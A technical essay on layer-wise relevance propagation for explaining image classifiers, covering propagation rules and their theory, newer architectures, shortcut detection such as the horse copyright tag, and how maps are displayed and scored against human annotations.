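Each line of the table except the first comes from a small composite, which assigns different propagation rules to different layers. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) argued for composites in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview*. For VGG-16, they used LRP-0 near the output, the epsilon rule in the middle, the gamma rule in the lower layers, and the bounded-input rule at the pixels.

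They chose a rule to suit each part of the network. Near the output, a few thousand neurons serve 1,000 classes, so one neuron often contributes to several, and a rule close to the gradient can keep those classes apart. In the middle, many stacked layers with shared weights produce spurious variation, which the epsilon rule filters out. In the lower layers, the gamma rule spreads relevance over a whole feature instead of scattering it over single pixels. They say this last choice is meant to help the viewer. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, likewise explain that the lower layers need smoother relevance because they are so close to the map people see.

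The overview compared the rules on a photograph of a castle. With LRP-0 in every layer, the map was noisy and did not focus on the castle. The epsilon rule alone gave a map that Montavon and colleagues called faithful but too sparse to understand easily. The gamma rule alone gave a more readable map, but it also marked a lamp post, which they took as a sign that the map was unfaithful. The composite marked the castle fully and left out the lamp post. The demonstration is helpful, but it assumes that VGG-16 did not use the lamp post. They did not test this by removing the lamp post, and the assumption could be wrong because castles and lamp posts may well appear together in training photographs.

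Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2020) tested composites more systematically in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. They acknowledged that composites had become a tacit practice because of how the maps looked to people, and set out to measure their effect. They compared composites with single rules by how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box that annotators had drawn around the object. Composites did better, and also separated the classes better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues concluded that composites represent the model's reasoning better, but a localisation score cannot establish that. The results do show that the castle example was not just luck, at least for that kind of network and for the aim of marking the object.

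### Deep Taylor decomposition and its critics

The 2017 paper that introduced the bounded-input rule also justified several rules mathematically, using a method called deep Taylor decomposition. The method treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the neurons below it. It takes a first-order Taylor expansion of that function around a root point, an input at which the relevance would be zero. Each lower neuron then receives a share of the relevance equal to the slope in its direction at the root point times its distance from that point.

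For h₁ in the small network, the relevance is 2 when the total x₁ − x₂ is 1, so one can write it as 2(x₁ − x₂). It is zero wherever the two inputs are equal, so every point (a, a) is a possible root point. The shares are then

x₁: 2(2 − a)  x₂: 2(a − 1)

The shares add up to 2 whatever a is. With a = 0, the root point is the origin and the shares are 4 and −2, as with LRP-0. With a = 1 they are 2 and 0, as with z-plus, and with a = 1.5 they are 1 and 1, as with the bounded-input rule for the range from 0 to 3. Each rule corresponds to a different way of looking for a root point. LRP-0 scales both inputs down until the total reaches zero, while z-plus scales down only the inputs that raise the total.

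The theory therefore gives reasons to prefer rules whose root points meet two conditions. The root point should be close to the actual input, because a Taylor expansion is a local approximation, and it should be a possible input, with no negative activations after a ReLU and no pixel values out of range. In this example, a = 1.5 gives the nearest root point of all, but it is also the only one of the three choices that gives x₂ a positive share for a neuron that x₂ suppresses.

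Sixt and Landgraf (2022) found in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the method reduces to gradient times input if the root points stay the same when the input changes slightly. If the root points may move with the input, the theory allows any explanation. The formula for h₁ allows different explanations even for a single neuron, since a = 2 would give all the relevance to x₂ and a = −1 would give 6 and −4.

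The theorem also needs the root point to lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning that the same ReLU neurons are active at both. Otherwise, the slope at one point doesn't tell us much about the other. When they checked this in practice, the root points they computed did not lie in the same region as the input. Deep Taylor decomposition is still useful for seeing how the rules are related, but after this critique it can't show that any of them describes the network correctly.

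### Two attempts at more stable scores

Nyiri and Gibaru tried to remove both the small denominators and the need to choose parameters. In their relative LRP, the message is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼRⱼ / Mⱼ

where Mⱼ is the number of inputs to neuron j. A further factor corrects for how many neurons in the upper layer each lower neuron feeds. Since Mⱼ is never close to zero, the messages cannot explode, except where the method has to rescale the branches of residual networks (networks in which some connections skip layers).

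In exchange, relative LRP conserves relevance only "up to a factor". This is a weak requirement, because any scores with a non-zero sum can be scaled to add up to the logit. Dropping zⱼ also changes what the scores measure. In LRP-0, dividing by zⱼ cancels the activation already in Rⱼ. Without the division, each route through the network counts in proportion to the activations of all the hidden neurons along it, so strongly active neurons get extra weight. In the lower layer of the small network, relative LRP gives 5 and 0.5.

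Relative LRP did well in Nyiri and Gibaru's own tests. On a classifier of cats and dogs, they kept the 15% of input values with the highest scores and set the rest to black. The classifier labelled 81% of the images correctly with relative LRP, against 62% with the best of the other rules. Relative LRP also came first when they ran VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on 2,000 images from 1,000 categories. On ResNet-50, however, the epsilon rule overflowed and the gamma rule gave very poor maps, which left only the alpha-beta rule for comparison. They did not test a composite, which was the obvious baseline by 2025.

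Binder and colleagues took another approach and asked how quickly LRP maps settle down when one averages them over many altered copies of an image, for example with added noise or shifted colours. They write the alpha-beta rule with a single parameter, so that their β = 0 is z-plus and their β = 1 is the version with weights of 2 and −1. For a network of n layers and a starting relevance of 1, they prove that a pixel's score cannot vary over a range wider than

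1 if β = 0, and 2ⁿ⁻¹(1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ if β > 0

Neither bound depends on the size of the network's weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient multiplies the weight norms of all the layers. But for β = 1 and 16 layers, the bound is about 3.2 billion, which is too large to be useful. The bound for z-plus is also loose. According to the formula, 185 copies are enough to keep a pixel's average within 0.1 of its true mean with 95% probability, but that margin is far larger than the average score in a 224 by 224 pixel image, which is about 0.00002.

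For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues made two separate averages of 25, 50 or 100 maps and measured the distance between them. The distances for the gradient were tens to tens of thousands of times larger than for the alpha-beta rule, but gradients are also on a different scale. After the averages were rescaled to equal length, the gradient's distances were about two to five times those of z-plus. With β = 1, the alpha-beta rule's advantage over the gradient was small, and it disappeared on ResNet-50 with averages of 25 maps. So z-plus maps settle faster than gradient maps, though a stable map may still be wrong. Binder and colleagues themselves connect the independence from weight norms to an earlier finding that randomising a network's upper layers changes LRP maps little.

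### Attention layers and other new architectures

The rules so far assume that a neuron sums its inputs using weights fixed by training. Transformers, which are now widely used in language and vision, break this assumption. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and its attention layers update each patch with a weighted average of values computed from all the patches. The network computes these weights separately for each image by comparing the patches and applying a softmax to the similarity scores. An attention layer therefore multiplies weights and values that both depend on the image.

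Achtibat and colleagues (2024) worked out rules for both steps in *AttnLRP*. For the product of an attention weight and a value, each factor gets half of the relevance. The reason is that one could treat either factor as the input and the other as its weight, and doing both would count the product twice. For the softmax, with similarity scores xᵢ, outputs sᵢ, and relevance Rⱼ′ at the outputs, the rule is

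Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

This formula does not conserve relevance. For example, similarity scores of 1 and 0 give softmax outputs of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the scores receive 0.27 and 0, and the remaining 0.73 is lost. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the softmax outputs unchanged but changes the scores' relevances to 0.54 and −0.27. So the map can depend on an offset that has no effect on the network's output, much as it can for logits.

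According to Lee and Millan Arias, the available software for AttnLRP needs a modified copy of every model it supports. Their system, DynamicLRP, instead works on the computation graph, the record of elementary operations that machine-learning software keeps to compute gradients. New architectures mostly rearrange the same operations, so a fixed set of rules can handle many architectures. With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound.

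The main technical obstacle is that the graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For an addition c = a + b, both slopes are 1, so the software does not keep a and b, but LRP uses them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones this step, continues down the graph until it can recover the missing values, and then divides the relevance. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing it in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. This is the rule from Bach and colleagues' counterexample, and it ignores signs. If a is 3 and b is −1, b gets a quarter of the relevance, with the same sign as a's share, even though b lowered the sum. Additions are common in modern networks because every skip connection ends in one.

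The system still did well on deletion scores, which compare how the output falls when one removes the highest-ranked pixels first with how it falls when one removes the lowest-ranked first. On a vision transformer it scored 1.46, the same as AttnLRP, while gradient times input scored about zero, no better than a random map. On VGG-16 it scored 1.77, against 1.69 for an existing LRP program called Zennit. Its advantage over Zennit came entirely from the test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. When Lee and Millan Arias removed the highest-ranked pixels first, Zennit's maps did slightly better, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did best.

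To match AttnLRP on the transformer, they set γ to 130 in the convolutional layer and 0.001 in the linear layers, and skipped the softmax. At 130 the rule is nearly equivalent to z-plus, and at 0.001 it is nearly equivalent to LRP-0. Analysts still have to find settings like these themselves, even with software that can apply LRP to almost any network.

### The rules as solutions of a transport problem

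Gibaru and Nyiri's theorem about conserving flows, which treats relevance as transported from the output to the pixels, also shows how the rules are related. The analyst supplies a reference number for each connection, and these numbers set the proportions in which each neuron divides its relevance. Using the contributions zᵢⱼ as the reference gives LRP-0, using only the positive contributions gives z-plus, and weighting the positive and negative contributions separately gives the alpha-beta rule.

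The analyst still has to choose the reference, as with the root point in deep Taylor decomposition. The new framework is more precise about when each rule conserves relevance, and it led Gibaru and Nyiri to the repaired alpha-beta rule and two further proposals.

One rule lets α vary from neuron to neuron. It sets α to the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and β to 1 − α. A very active neuron then sends most of its relevance to the inputs that excited it, and a weakly active one sends most of it to the inputs that inhibited it. Since neither α nor β is negative in a ReLU network, inhibiting inputs get positive relevance. In the lower layer of the small network, this rule gives x₁ 2.67 and x₂ 2.33, which is nearly equal credit, although removing x₂ would raise the output.

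The other proposal, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, compares the flow on each connection with the reference, over the whole network at once. Its results can change when the network's weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the output the same. In Gibaru and Nyiri's example, multiplying a hidden ReLU neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 raises the relevance that passes through the neuron from 3.33 to 4.29, while z-plus gives 4 in both cases.

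They tested these rules on VGG-16, using each rule throughout the network:

| Rule | Deletion score | Localisation score | Absorbed by biases | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.736 | 92% | 0.11 |
| z-plus | 0.431 | 0.816 | 16% | 0.16 |
| Alpha-beta (2, −1), repaired | 0.431 | 0.855 | 32% | 0.26 |
| Activity-dependent α | 0.419 | 0.785 | 10% | 0.24 |
| Sinkhorn, positive contributions | 0.329 | 0.642 | 9% | 22 |
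| Sinkhorn, both signs | 0.427 | 0.820 | 40% | 93 |
| Random map | −0.001 | 0.577 | – | – |

The deletion scores come from 200 ImageNet photographs and are not on the same scale as Lee and Millan Arias's. The localisation scores give the share of the map's relevance, ignoring sign, that fell on the animal in 200 photographs of cats and dogs. The two scores can rank the rules very differently. LRP-0 puts more of its relevance on the animal than the first Sinkhorn version does, yet its deletion score is barely above that of a random map. The z-plus and alpha-beta rules, which are also fast, have the best deletion scores. The comparison does not include the epsilon rule, the gamma rule or any composite.

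The rules ranked differently on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which has skip connections and an activation function that can give negative values. Some of its neurons therefore receive only negative contributions. Z-plus passes relevance only through positive contributions, so relevance is lost at these neurons, and the map for the typical image lost 45% of the logit. With a repair for these neurons, z-plus reached a deletion score of 0.216, the same as LRP-0, which had been almost useless on VGG-16. The repaired alpha-beta rule conserved the total only because huge positive and negative scores cancelled. Ignoring sign, the relevance in a typical map added up to 21 times the logit. The activity-dependent rule did best, with a deletion score of 0.249. A rule that works well on VGG-16, where much of the evidence for LRP comes from, may therefore do poorly on a newer network.

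### How to choose, and what to report

The choice depends first on what the map is for. Someone who wants to see the evidence against a label cannot use z-plus in every layer, and should be cautious about a large γ or ε. Explaining why the network chose one class over another also requires a rule close to the gradient in the upper layers. Z-plus in the lower layers is a reasonable start for getting a rough idea of which regions mattered in a VGG-type network. In a residual network or a transformer, a useful first check is how much relevance reaches the pixels and how large the scores become before they cancel.

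Several candidate composites will usually remain. The analyst can compare them on a separate set of images, using tests that change the input or the model, and choose one before looking at the maps of interest. These tests have weaknesses too, but their results depend on what the network does.

Because the rule can change the sign of a pixel's score, a heatmap labelled only "LRP" leaves out something essential. A reader who wants to reproduce or judge it needs to know:

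- the rule and its parameters in every layer, with the formula or the sign convention for β
- which score the relevance started from
- how the analyst treated biases, normalisation, pooling and skip connections, and with what version of which software
- the sum of the pixel scores next to the logit, and the pixel range if the bounded-input rule came in
- what the map looks like under at least one other defensible composite.

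If a region's relevance changes sign between two composites of propagation rules, we can't tell from the map whether the region counted for or against the class, and the report should include this caveat.

Analysts should not try several rules on the same photograph and keep the map that looks best, though this is tempting and happens even in careful work. Nyiri and Gibaru write that they "naturally want the contributions of pixels to focus on the object", and count it in favour of relative LRP that its maps do so. For photographs of anemone fish, the highest-ranked pixels fell mostly on the fish, and they credited the method with locating the object well. For ice cream, none of the rules did well, and they concluded that the network was probably using something else in the picture. Both conclusions may be true. But if analysts credit the method for a good match and attribute a bad one to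 the network, no result could count against the method. Nyiri and Gibaru do concede that object masks are not enough when a network uses the background.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, warn earth scientists about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Choosing the rule by eye makes these more likely, because it selects for plausibility. Suppose one composite marks the cat and the road, and another marks only the cat. An analyst who publishes the second map because it looks cleaner removes the only hint that the classifier might be using the road. Readers will then take the map as evidence that the classifier relies on the cat.

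## Inspecting relevance maps by eye

Even after fixing the propagation rule in advance, analysts usually look at the maps and judge whether they make sense. Bach and colleagues did this throughout the 2015 paper. Besides the tabby cat on the road, they showed maps for drawn shapes, handwritten digits and aeroplanes. Some of these maps are much stronger evidence than others.

### The demonstrations of 2015

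Bach and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on small tiles of drawn shapes. A tile counted as positive if it contained at least one polygon, whether or not it also contained circles. They then cut a larger picture into overlapping tiles, made a relevance map for each and averaged the maps. As they expected, the result fitted the task. Pixels near polygons were yellow to red (positive), pixels near circles were light blue (weakly negative), and empty areas were green (about zero). They called this plausible and inferred that the method could locate structures smaller than the tiles, although the training labels gave no positions.

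This expectation was loose. If the classifier only detected polygons, circles would not count against the label, and a map with green circles would have looked just as sensible. The blue may reflect something the classifier had learned, since many negative tiles presumably contained circles, but the map alone can't confirm that.

People can say more precisely what a relevance map should show for digits, because they know which strokes distinguish them. A 1, for example, needs a vertical bar and an empty space where the top of a 7 would be. Bach and colleagues trained several neural networks on digits and used LRP-0 to explain the same image for two classes. For a 4, the blank gap at the top counted strongly towards "4" and against "9", because a 9 would have a stroke closing the loop. For a 3, the middle stroke counted towards both "3" and "8", while the missing connections on the left counted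 towards "3" and against "8". The pattern was similar for networks with different activation functions, and the researchers concluded that the explanations were stable.

I find the digits the most convincing of these demonstrations. The prediction was that a particular blank area would change sign between two maps of the same image, which would not happen if the method merely traced the ink. Bach and colleagues also flipped pixels and watched how the output changed. In a separate check on a smaller network, they compared the maps with how often each class of digit had ink at each pixel in the training images. The two often agreed, which they took as a sign that the maps were plausible. But this agreement doesn't show that the network relied on those ink patterns, because a network need not use every regularity in its data.

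The aeroplanes came from Pascal VOC, a benchmark of photographs containing 20 kinds of object. Researchers at the benchmark's workshops had already suspected that classifiers used the sky as a clue. Bach and colleagues compared three photographs that had fairly blue skies with one that had a less blue sky, and inferred that blue sky seemed to contribute to the classification. They also noticed that the planes' tails consistently received negative scores, but didn't explain why.

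Relevance on the sky falls outside the object, as does the relevance on wood and plaster that they called "false responses" in a cat photograph. The relevance on the sky was easier to accept because someone had predicted it. When two photographs of toilet paper gave unconvincing maps, they pointed out that the classifier's scores for those images were low, and that a weaker classifier should give less convincing maps. This explanation is reasonable, but they found it after seeing the maps.

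### The horse classifier and the source tag

The best reason to inspect relevance maps by eye is that doing so can reveal a shortcut nobody thought to test for. A shortcut, also called a Clever Hans feature, is a feature that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the object. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used Pascal VOC photographs to compare a neural network pre-trained on ImageNet with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, a more detailed relative of the bag-of-words summary. The two were almost equally good on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the horse photographs above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher classifier. For one photograph, the network's map marked the horse, while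 the Fisher classifier's map put almost all its relevance in the bottom-left corner, where there was a small copyright tag.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined the case in more detail in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, all from the same horse-themed picture site. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without reporting the tags, since few people look through all 9,963 photographs. Test accuracy could not expose the problem because the test photographs had the tags too.

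Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse, and the relevance in the corner disappeared, but the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher classifier labelled it "horse". The heatmap had shown them what to edit, and the edits established that the Fisher classifier was relying on the tag.

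They suggest two reasons why the Fisher classifier learned this. First, the classifier describes the whole image, three strips and four quarters separately, so it can give special weight to whatever appears in one corner. Second, the training set was small and not very varied, whereas the neural network had already learned about animals from ImageNet.

The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them. It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", and the relevance map for that image showed strong evidence against "boat".

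### Searching through many maps

Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps carefully. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person only has to inspect the groups. It works as follows:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
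4. Use the links to find out how many groups the maps form, and inspect examples from each.

Step 4 relies on a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if maps i and j have a link and 0 otherwise. Let W be the matrix of these values, and D the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. Then L = D − W, and for any list v that gives each map a number,

vᵀLv = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)²

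This is zero only when linked maps have the same number. If the maps form three groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, and L has exactly three eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so some of these eigenvalues are small instead of zero. The number of eigenvalues before a sudden jump in the sorted list then suggests how many groups there are. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L to compare classes of different sizes.

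SpRAy sorted the Fisher classifier's horse maps into four groups. In one, relevance fell on the horse and rider, and in another on the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two contained maps that marked the tag, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares where relevance lies, and the tag's position differs between the two formats. For the same reason, SpRAy could miss a shortcut that appears in a different place in every image. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag.

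SpRAy also revealed a problem in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes. The programmers had made each photograph square by repeating its border pixels to fill the missing strips. In aeroplane photographs, this often produced smooth blue strips, and one group of maps showed strong relevance there. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the network was using these strips to recognise aeroplanes by filling them in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score for aeroplane photographs, and random noise lowered it most. Sky-blue strips raised the score for photographs without aeroplanes. The network still relied mainly on the planes themselves, so this was a weaker shortcut than the horse tag.

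The evidence about the hurdles is less direct. Both classifiers found more of the horses in photographs with hurdles, which might suggest that both used the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded from the maps that only the Fisher classifier did, and that the neural network responded to horses seen from the front in mid-jump. They may well be right, but erasing the hurdles would have been a better test.

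Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for correcting such classifiers when there is little data and the shortcut is very strong, as often happens in medicine. Four of the methods need group labels, which record an image's class and whether the image contains the shortcut. Since these labels are rarely available, Delzer and Bender tested the four methods with the true labels and again with labels obtained through SpRAy.

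Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It adds altered copies of the training images to break the link between shortcut and label, and it does not need group labels. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images went against the shortcut. Researchers also need these images, such as horses without tags, to check whether a correction worked, but the validation data had so few that choosing between corrected models became unreliable. SpRAy can therefore find a shortcut like the horse tag, but a classifier may still rely on shortcuts when SpRAy finds none.

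### When the inspector does not know what to look for

The horse tag was visible and odd enough to recognise once someone looked at the corner. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested less favourable cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs by adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

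They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut by adding the signal to images that a model did not assign to the chosen class and counting how often the model switched to that class. A model counted as relying on the signal if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

To score the maps, they used the structural similarity index, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. For a model that relies on the tag, the similarity should be high, and for a normal model it should be low:

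| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For dogs, the gradient maps of the normal model were even slightly closer to the ideal. An inspector who saw a bright tag on such a map could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model relied on it. None of the methods reliably indicated whether the model relied on the blurred background, even when the inspector knew what to look for.

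Adebayo and colleagues also considered an inspector who only has images without the signal. They compared maps from the normal model and the model with the shortcut on such images, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. The scores are a little hard to interpret, because three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the hand X-rays with the tag, so the two models' maps did look different. But an inspector couldn't tell from this difference that a tag was missing, and usually has no normal model for comparison.

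They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. For classifiers with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had received the warning. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user has named in advance.

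None of the four attribution methods was LRP, so the numbers do not apply directly to it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, proposes a different way to measure whether explanations can expose an unknown shortcut and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may.

These results are compatible with the horse case. The inspectors didn't know about the tag, but they looked at photographs that contained it and at maps for the class the tag predicted. Adebayo and colleagues recommend these conditions for confirming a suspected shortcut. Editing the photographs also mattered, because a bright spot on the tag could have been a false alarm.

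### How the display changes what people see

To turn the relevance map of a colour image into a picture, the analyst first has to decide how to combine the three scores of each pixel. Here are three made-up pixels:

| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue | Sum | Sum ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −5 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −3 | −1 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

Adding the scores makes A and B look the same. Ignoring the signs makes A by far the brightest and makes C, which counts against the class, brighter than B. Showing only positive sums would hide C altogether. Adding the signed scores fits LRP best because it preserves the total.

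The next decision is how to scale the scores. Bach and colleagues divided the map for the drawn shapes by its largest absolute value. If one pixel scores 50 and every pixel in a region scores 5, the region appears at a tenth of full strength and may be almost invisible. The strongest pixel of every map also gets the full colour, however small the logit, so a classifier that barely responded to an image can appear to have strong evidence. A shared scale for all images avoids this, though weak maps may then be hard to see. Lapuschkin and colleagues brightened faint areas in maps of a video game by taking the square root of the normalised scores, which raises 0.04 to 0.2.

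Colours also affect the impression a map gives. Bach and colleagues used a scale in which zero is green, a strong colour for pixels that contributed nothing. A scale with white at zero and different colours for positive and negative scores is easier to read. In some figures, they also drew the photograph's main edges over the map. The edges help viewers find the object, but they can make a vague patch of relevance appear to follow the object's outline. In other figures, they reduced the map to two levels, relevant or not, which hides how strong the relevance is and makes the size of the marked area depend on the threshold.

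The choice of images may matter most. *Analyzing Classifiers* partly avoids the problem of hand-picked examples by averaging maps over random samples of 47 to 177 images per class. The Fisher classifier's average horse map still had a bright bottom-left corner, so the pattern was not peculiar to the first photograph. Averaging reveals a tag that is always in the same place, but it would blur one whose position varies.

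Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured how much the display affects people's judgement. They showed maps from Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, blurry maps, as heatmaps, contour lines or two-level masks. Each of the 90 participants saw only one type of display and completed 60 trials. In each trial, the participant saw nine versions of the same map with different settings, such as thresholds, and selected every version that captured the object well. The maps were deliberately imperfect. A third covered the object and much else, a third covered only part of the object, and a third partly overlapped it.

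The type of display made little difference when a map matched the object badly, but mattered more as the match improved. Zhao and colleagues measured the match as the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. For every increase of 0.1 in this measure, participants selected about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps and 0.44 more with masks. For example, one participant accepted six versions of a polar bear map shown as heatmaps, while another accepted only three versions of the same map shown as masks. The first participant seems to have discounted the dimmer areas around the bear, which a mask cannot show as dimmer.

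Participants were also more tolerant of maps that covered too much. They selected 3.6 of the nine versions on average when the map spilled over the object, but 2.4 when it covered too little. For maps that spilled over, the averages were 4.2 with contours, 3.9 with heatmaps and 2.6 with masks. If this also holds for relevance maps, people may overlook a shortcut next to the object, such as the road under a cat. The study did not vary the treatment of colour channels or signs, and participants judged only whether a map matched the object, so the results can't show which display gives a more accurate idea of the model.

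### A procedure for inspection

An inspection is more informative if the analyst makes as many decisions as possible before seeing the maps:

1. Draw the images at random from each class of interest, and keep all of them in the report or its appendix. If a shortcut appears in a fraction p of the images, a sample of n misses it entirely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the horse tag, with p about 0.2, 14 images are enough for a 95% chance of including at least one. A shortcut in 1% of the images requires 299.
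2. Add a separate random sample of wrong predictions. A car that the classifier labels "horse" can expose a tag more clearly than another horse would.
3. Write down what the maps should look like if the classifier uses the object, and what they should look like if it uses some likely shortcut. Also decide what would count as a failure of the map.
4. Fix the propagation rules, the treatment of colour channels and signs, and the colour scale, and use them for every image. Show the map next to the photograph as well as on top of it.
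5. Explain at least two classes for each image, normally the predicted class and the runner-up. If the maps for "tabby cat" and "fox" look the same, they don't explain why the classifier chose the cat. As with the 4 and the 9, the most useful predictions are about what should change between the two maps.
6. Ask a second person to describe the maps without seeing the first person's notes, and report where they disagree. If there are too many maps to inspect, cluster them and sample from every group, including the small ones.
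7. Test every suspicion by editing images. Remove the suspected feature from images that have it, add it to images that don't, and make an edit of the same size elsewhere as a control. If the output changes no more than it does for the control, the bright area may be a false alarm.

The sample size in step 1 only makes it likely that the sample contains the shortcut. The inspector still has to notice it, and the people who looked through the neural network's maps for all 20 classes missed the aeroplane borders.

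## Scoring maps against human annotations and eye movements

Inspecting maps by eye is slow, and inspectors can disagree about whether a map looks right. A localisation score instead measures how much of the map falls inside a region that people have marked. Other scores compare the map with a record of where people looked. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) treat scores based on human-drawn regions as measures of plausibility. They note that these measures are still partly subjective, because people decide which parts of the image are important.

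### Localisation scores

Let M be the marked region, Rₚ the score of pixel p, and T the set of pixels that the map ranks highest. Common localisation scores are:

- **Pointing game:** a map scores a hit if its single highest pixel lies in M. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of maps.
- **Share inside the mask:** Σ(p in M) Rₚ / Σ(all p) Rₚ
- **Precision:** |T ∩ M| / |T|
- **Intersection over union (IoU):** |T ∩ M| / |T ∪ M|

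If an image has 100 pixels, the mask covers 20 of them, and 12 of the map's top 20 pixels are inside the mask, the precision is 12/20, or 60%. The top 20 pixels and the mask together cover 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 pixels, so the IoU is 12/28, or about 0.43. If 20 pixels were picked at random, 4 would fall inside the mask on average, which gives a precision of 20% and an IoU of about 0.11.

Precision and IoU do not measure how strong the relevance is. If one of the 8 top pixels outside the mask scores 6, the other 19 top pixels score 1 each, and the rest of the image scores zero, then 12/25 (48%) of the relevance is inside the mask and the pointing game is a miss. If the strong pixel is instead one of the 12 inside, the share is 17/25 (68%) and the pointing game is a hit, but precision and IoU are unchanged.

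They also depend on how many pixels the analyst keeps. If 18 of the top 40 pixels are inside the mask, precision drops to 45%, but IoU stays at 0.43 (18/42).

The share of relevance inside the mask depends on how negative scores are counted. Suppose the positive scores add up to 9 inside the mask and 2 outside, and the negative scores to −1 inside and −5 outside. With the signs kept, the share inside is 8/5, or 160%. Kohlbrenner and colleagues counted only positive relevance when they compared composites, which would give 9/11, or 82%. Gibaru and Nyiri ignored the signs, which would give 10/17, or 59%. With their method, evidence against the animal raises a map's score if it lies on the animal.

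### What a score has to beat

If a map spreads its relevance evenly, the share inside the mask equals the mask's share of the image. In Gibaru and Nyiri's photographs of cats and dogs, the animal filled 58% of the frame, so the random map's score of 0.577 is what one would expect. LRP-0 scored 0.736, which is only 1.27 times the animal's share of the frame, and z-plus scored 0.816, which is 1.41 times. The highest possible ratio is 1.72, for a map with all its relevance on the animal.

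Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, call this ratio enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the map inside the region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

The corrected score equals 1 for a uniform map. The correction is needed because hospitals frame the chest differently, which would change the raw share even if the network behaved the same way.

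Chance is often too easy a baseline for photographs, because people tend to put their subject near the middle. A fixed blob at the centre can score well without using the image or the network. Suppose the 100 pixels in the example form a 10 by 10 grid, and the object fills a block 4 pixels wide and 5 high near the centre. A fixed block of the same size placed one row too low still covers 16 of the object's 20 pixels. Its precision is 80% and its IoU is 16/24 = 0.67, so it easily beats the map in the example.

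A map of edges or contrast is another useful baseline, since it depends on the image but not on the network. If a relevance map scores no better than this baseline, its localisation score is no evidence that it contains information about the classifier. For high scores, the natural comparison is how well one person's marks agree with another's.

### What the human standard records

Annotators mark an object by tracing its outline to make a mask or by drawing a rectangular box around it. Boxes are quicker to draw but less exact. A circular object fills only 79% of a tight square box, so a map that matched the object perfectly would have an IoU of 0.79 with the box, and relevance in the empty corners would count as correct. A localisation score that uses one outline per image doesn't account for how much another annotator's outline would have differed.

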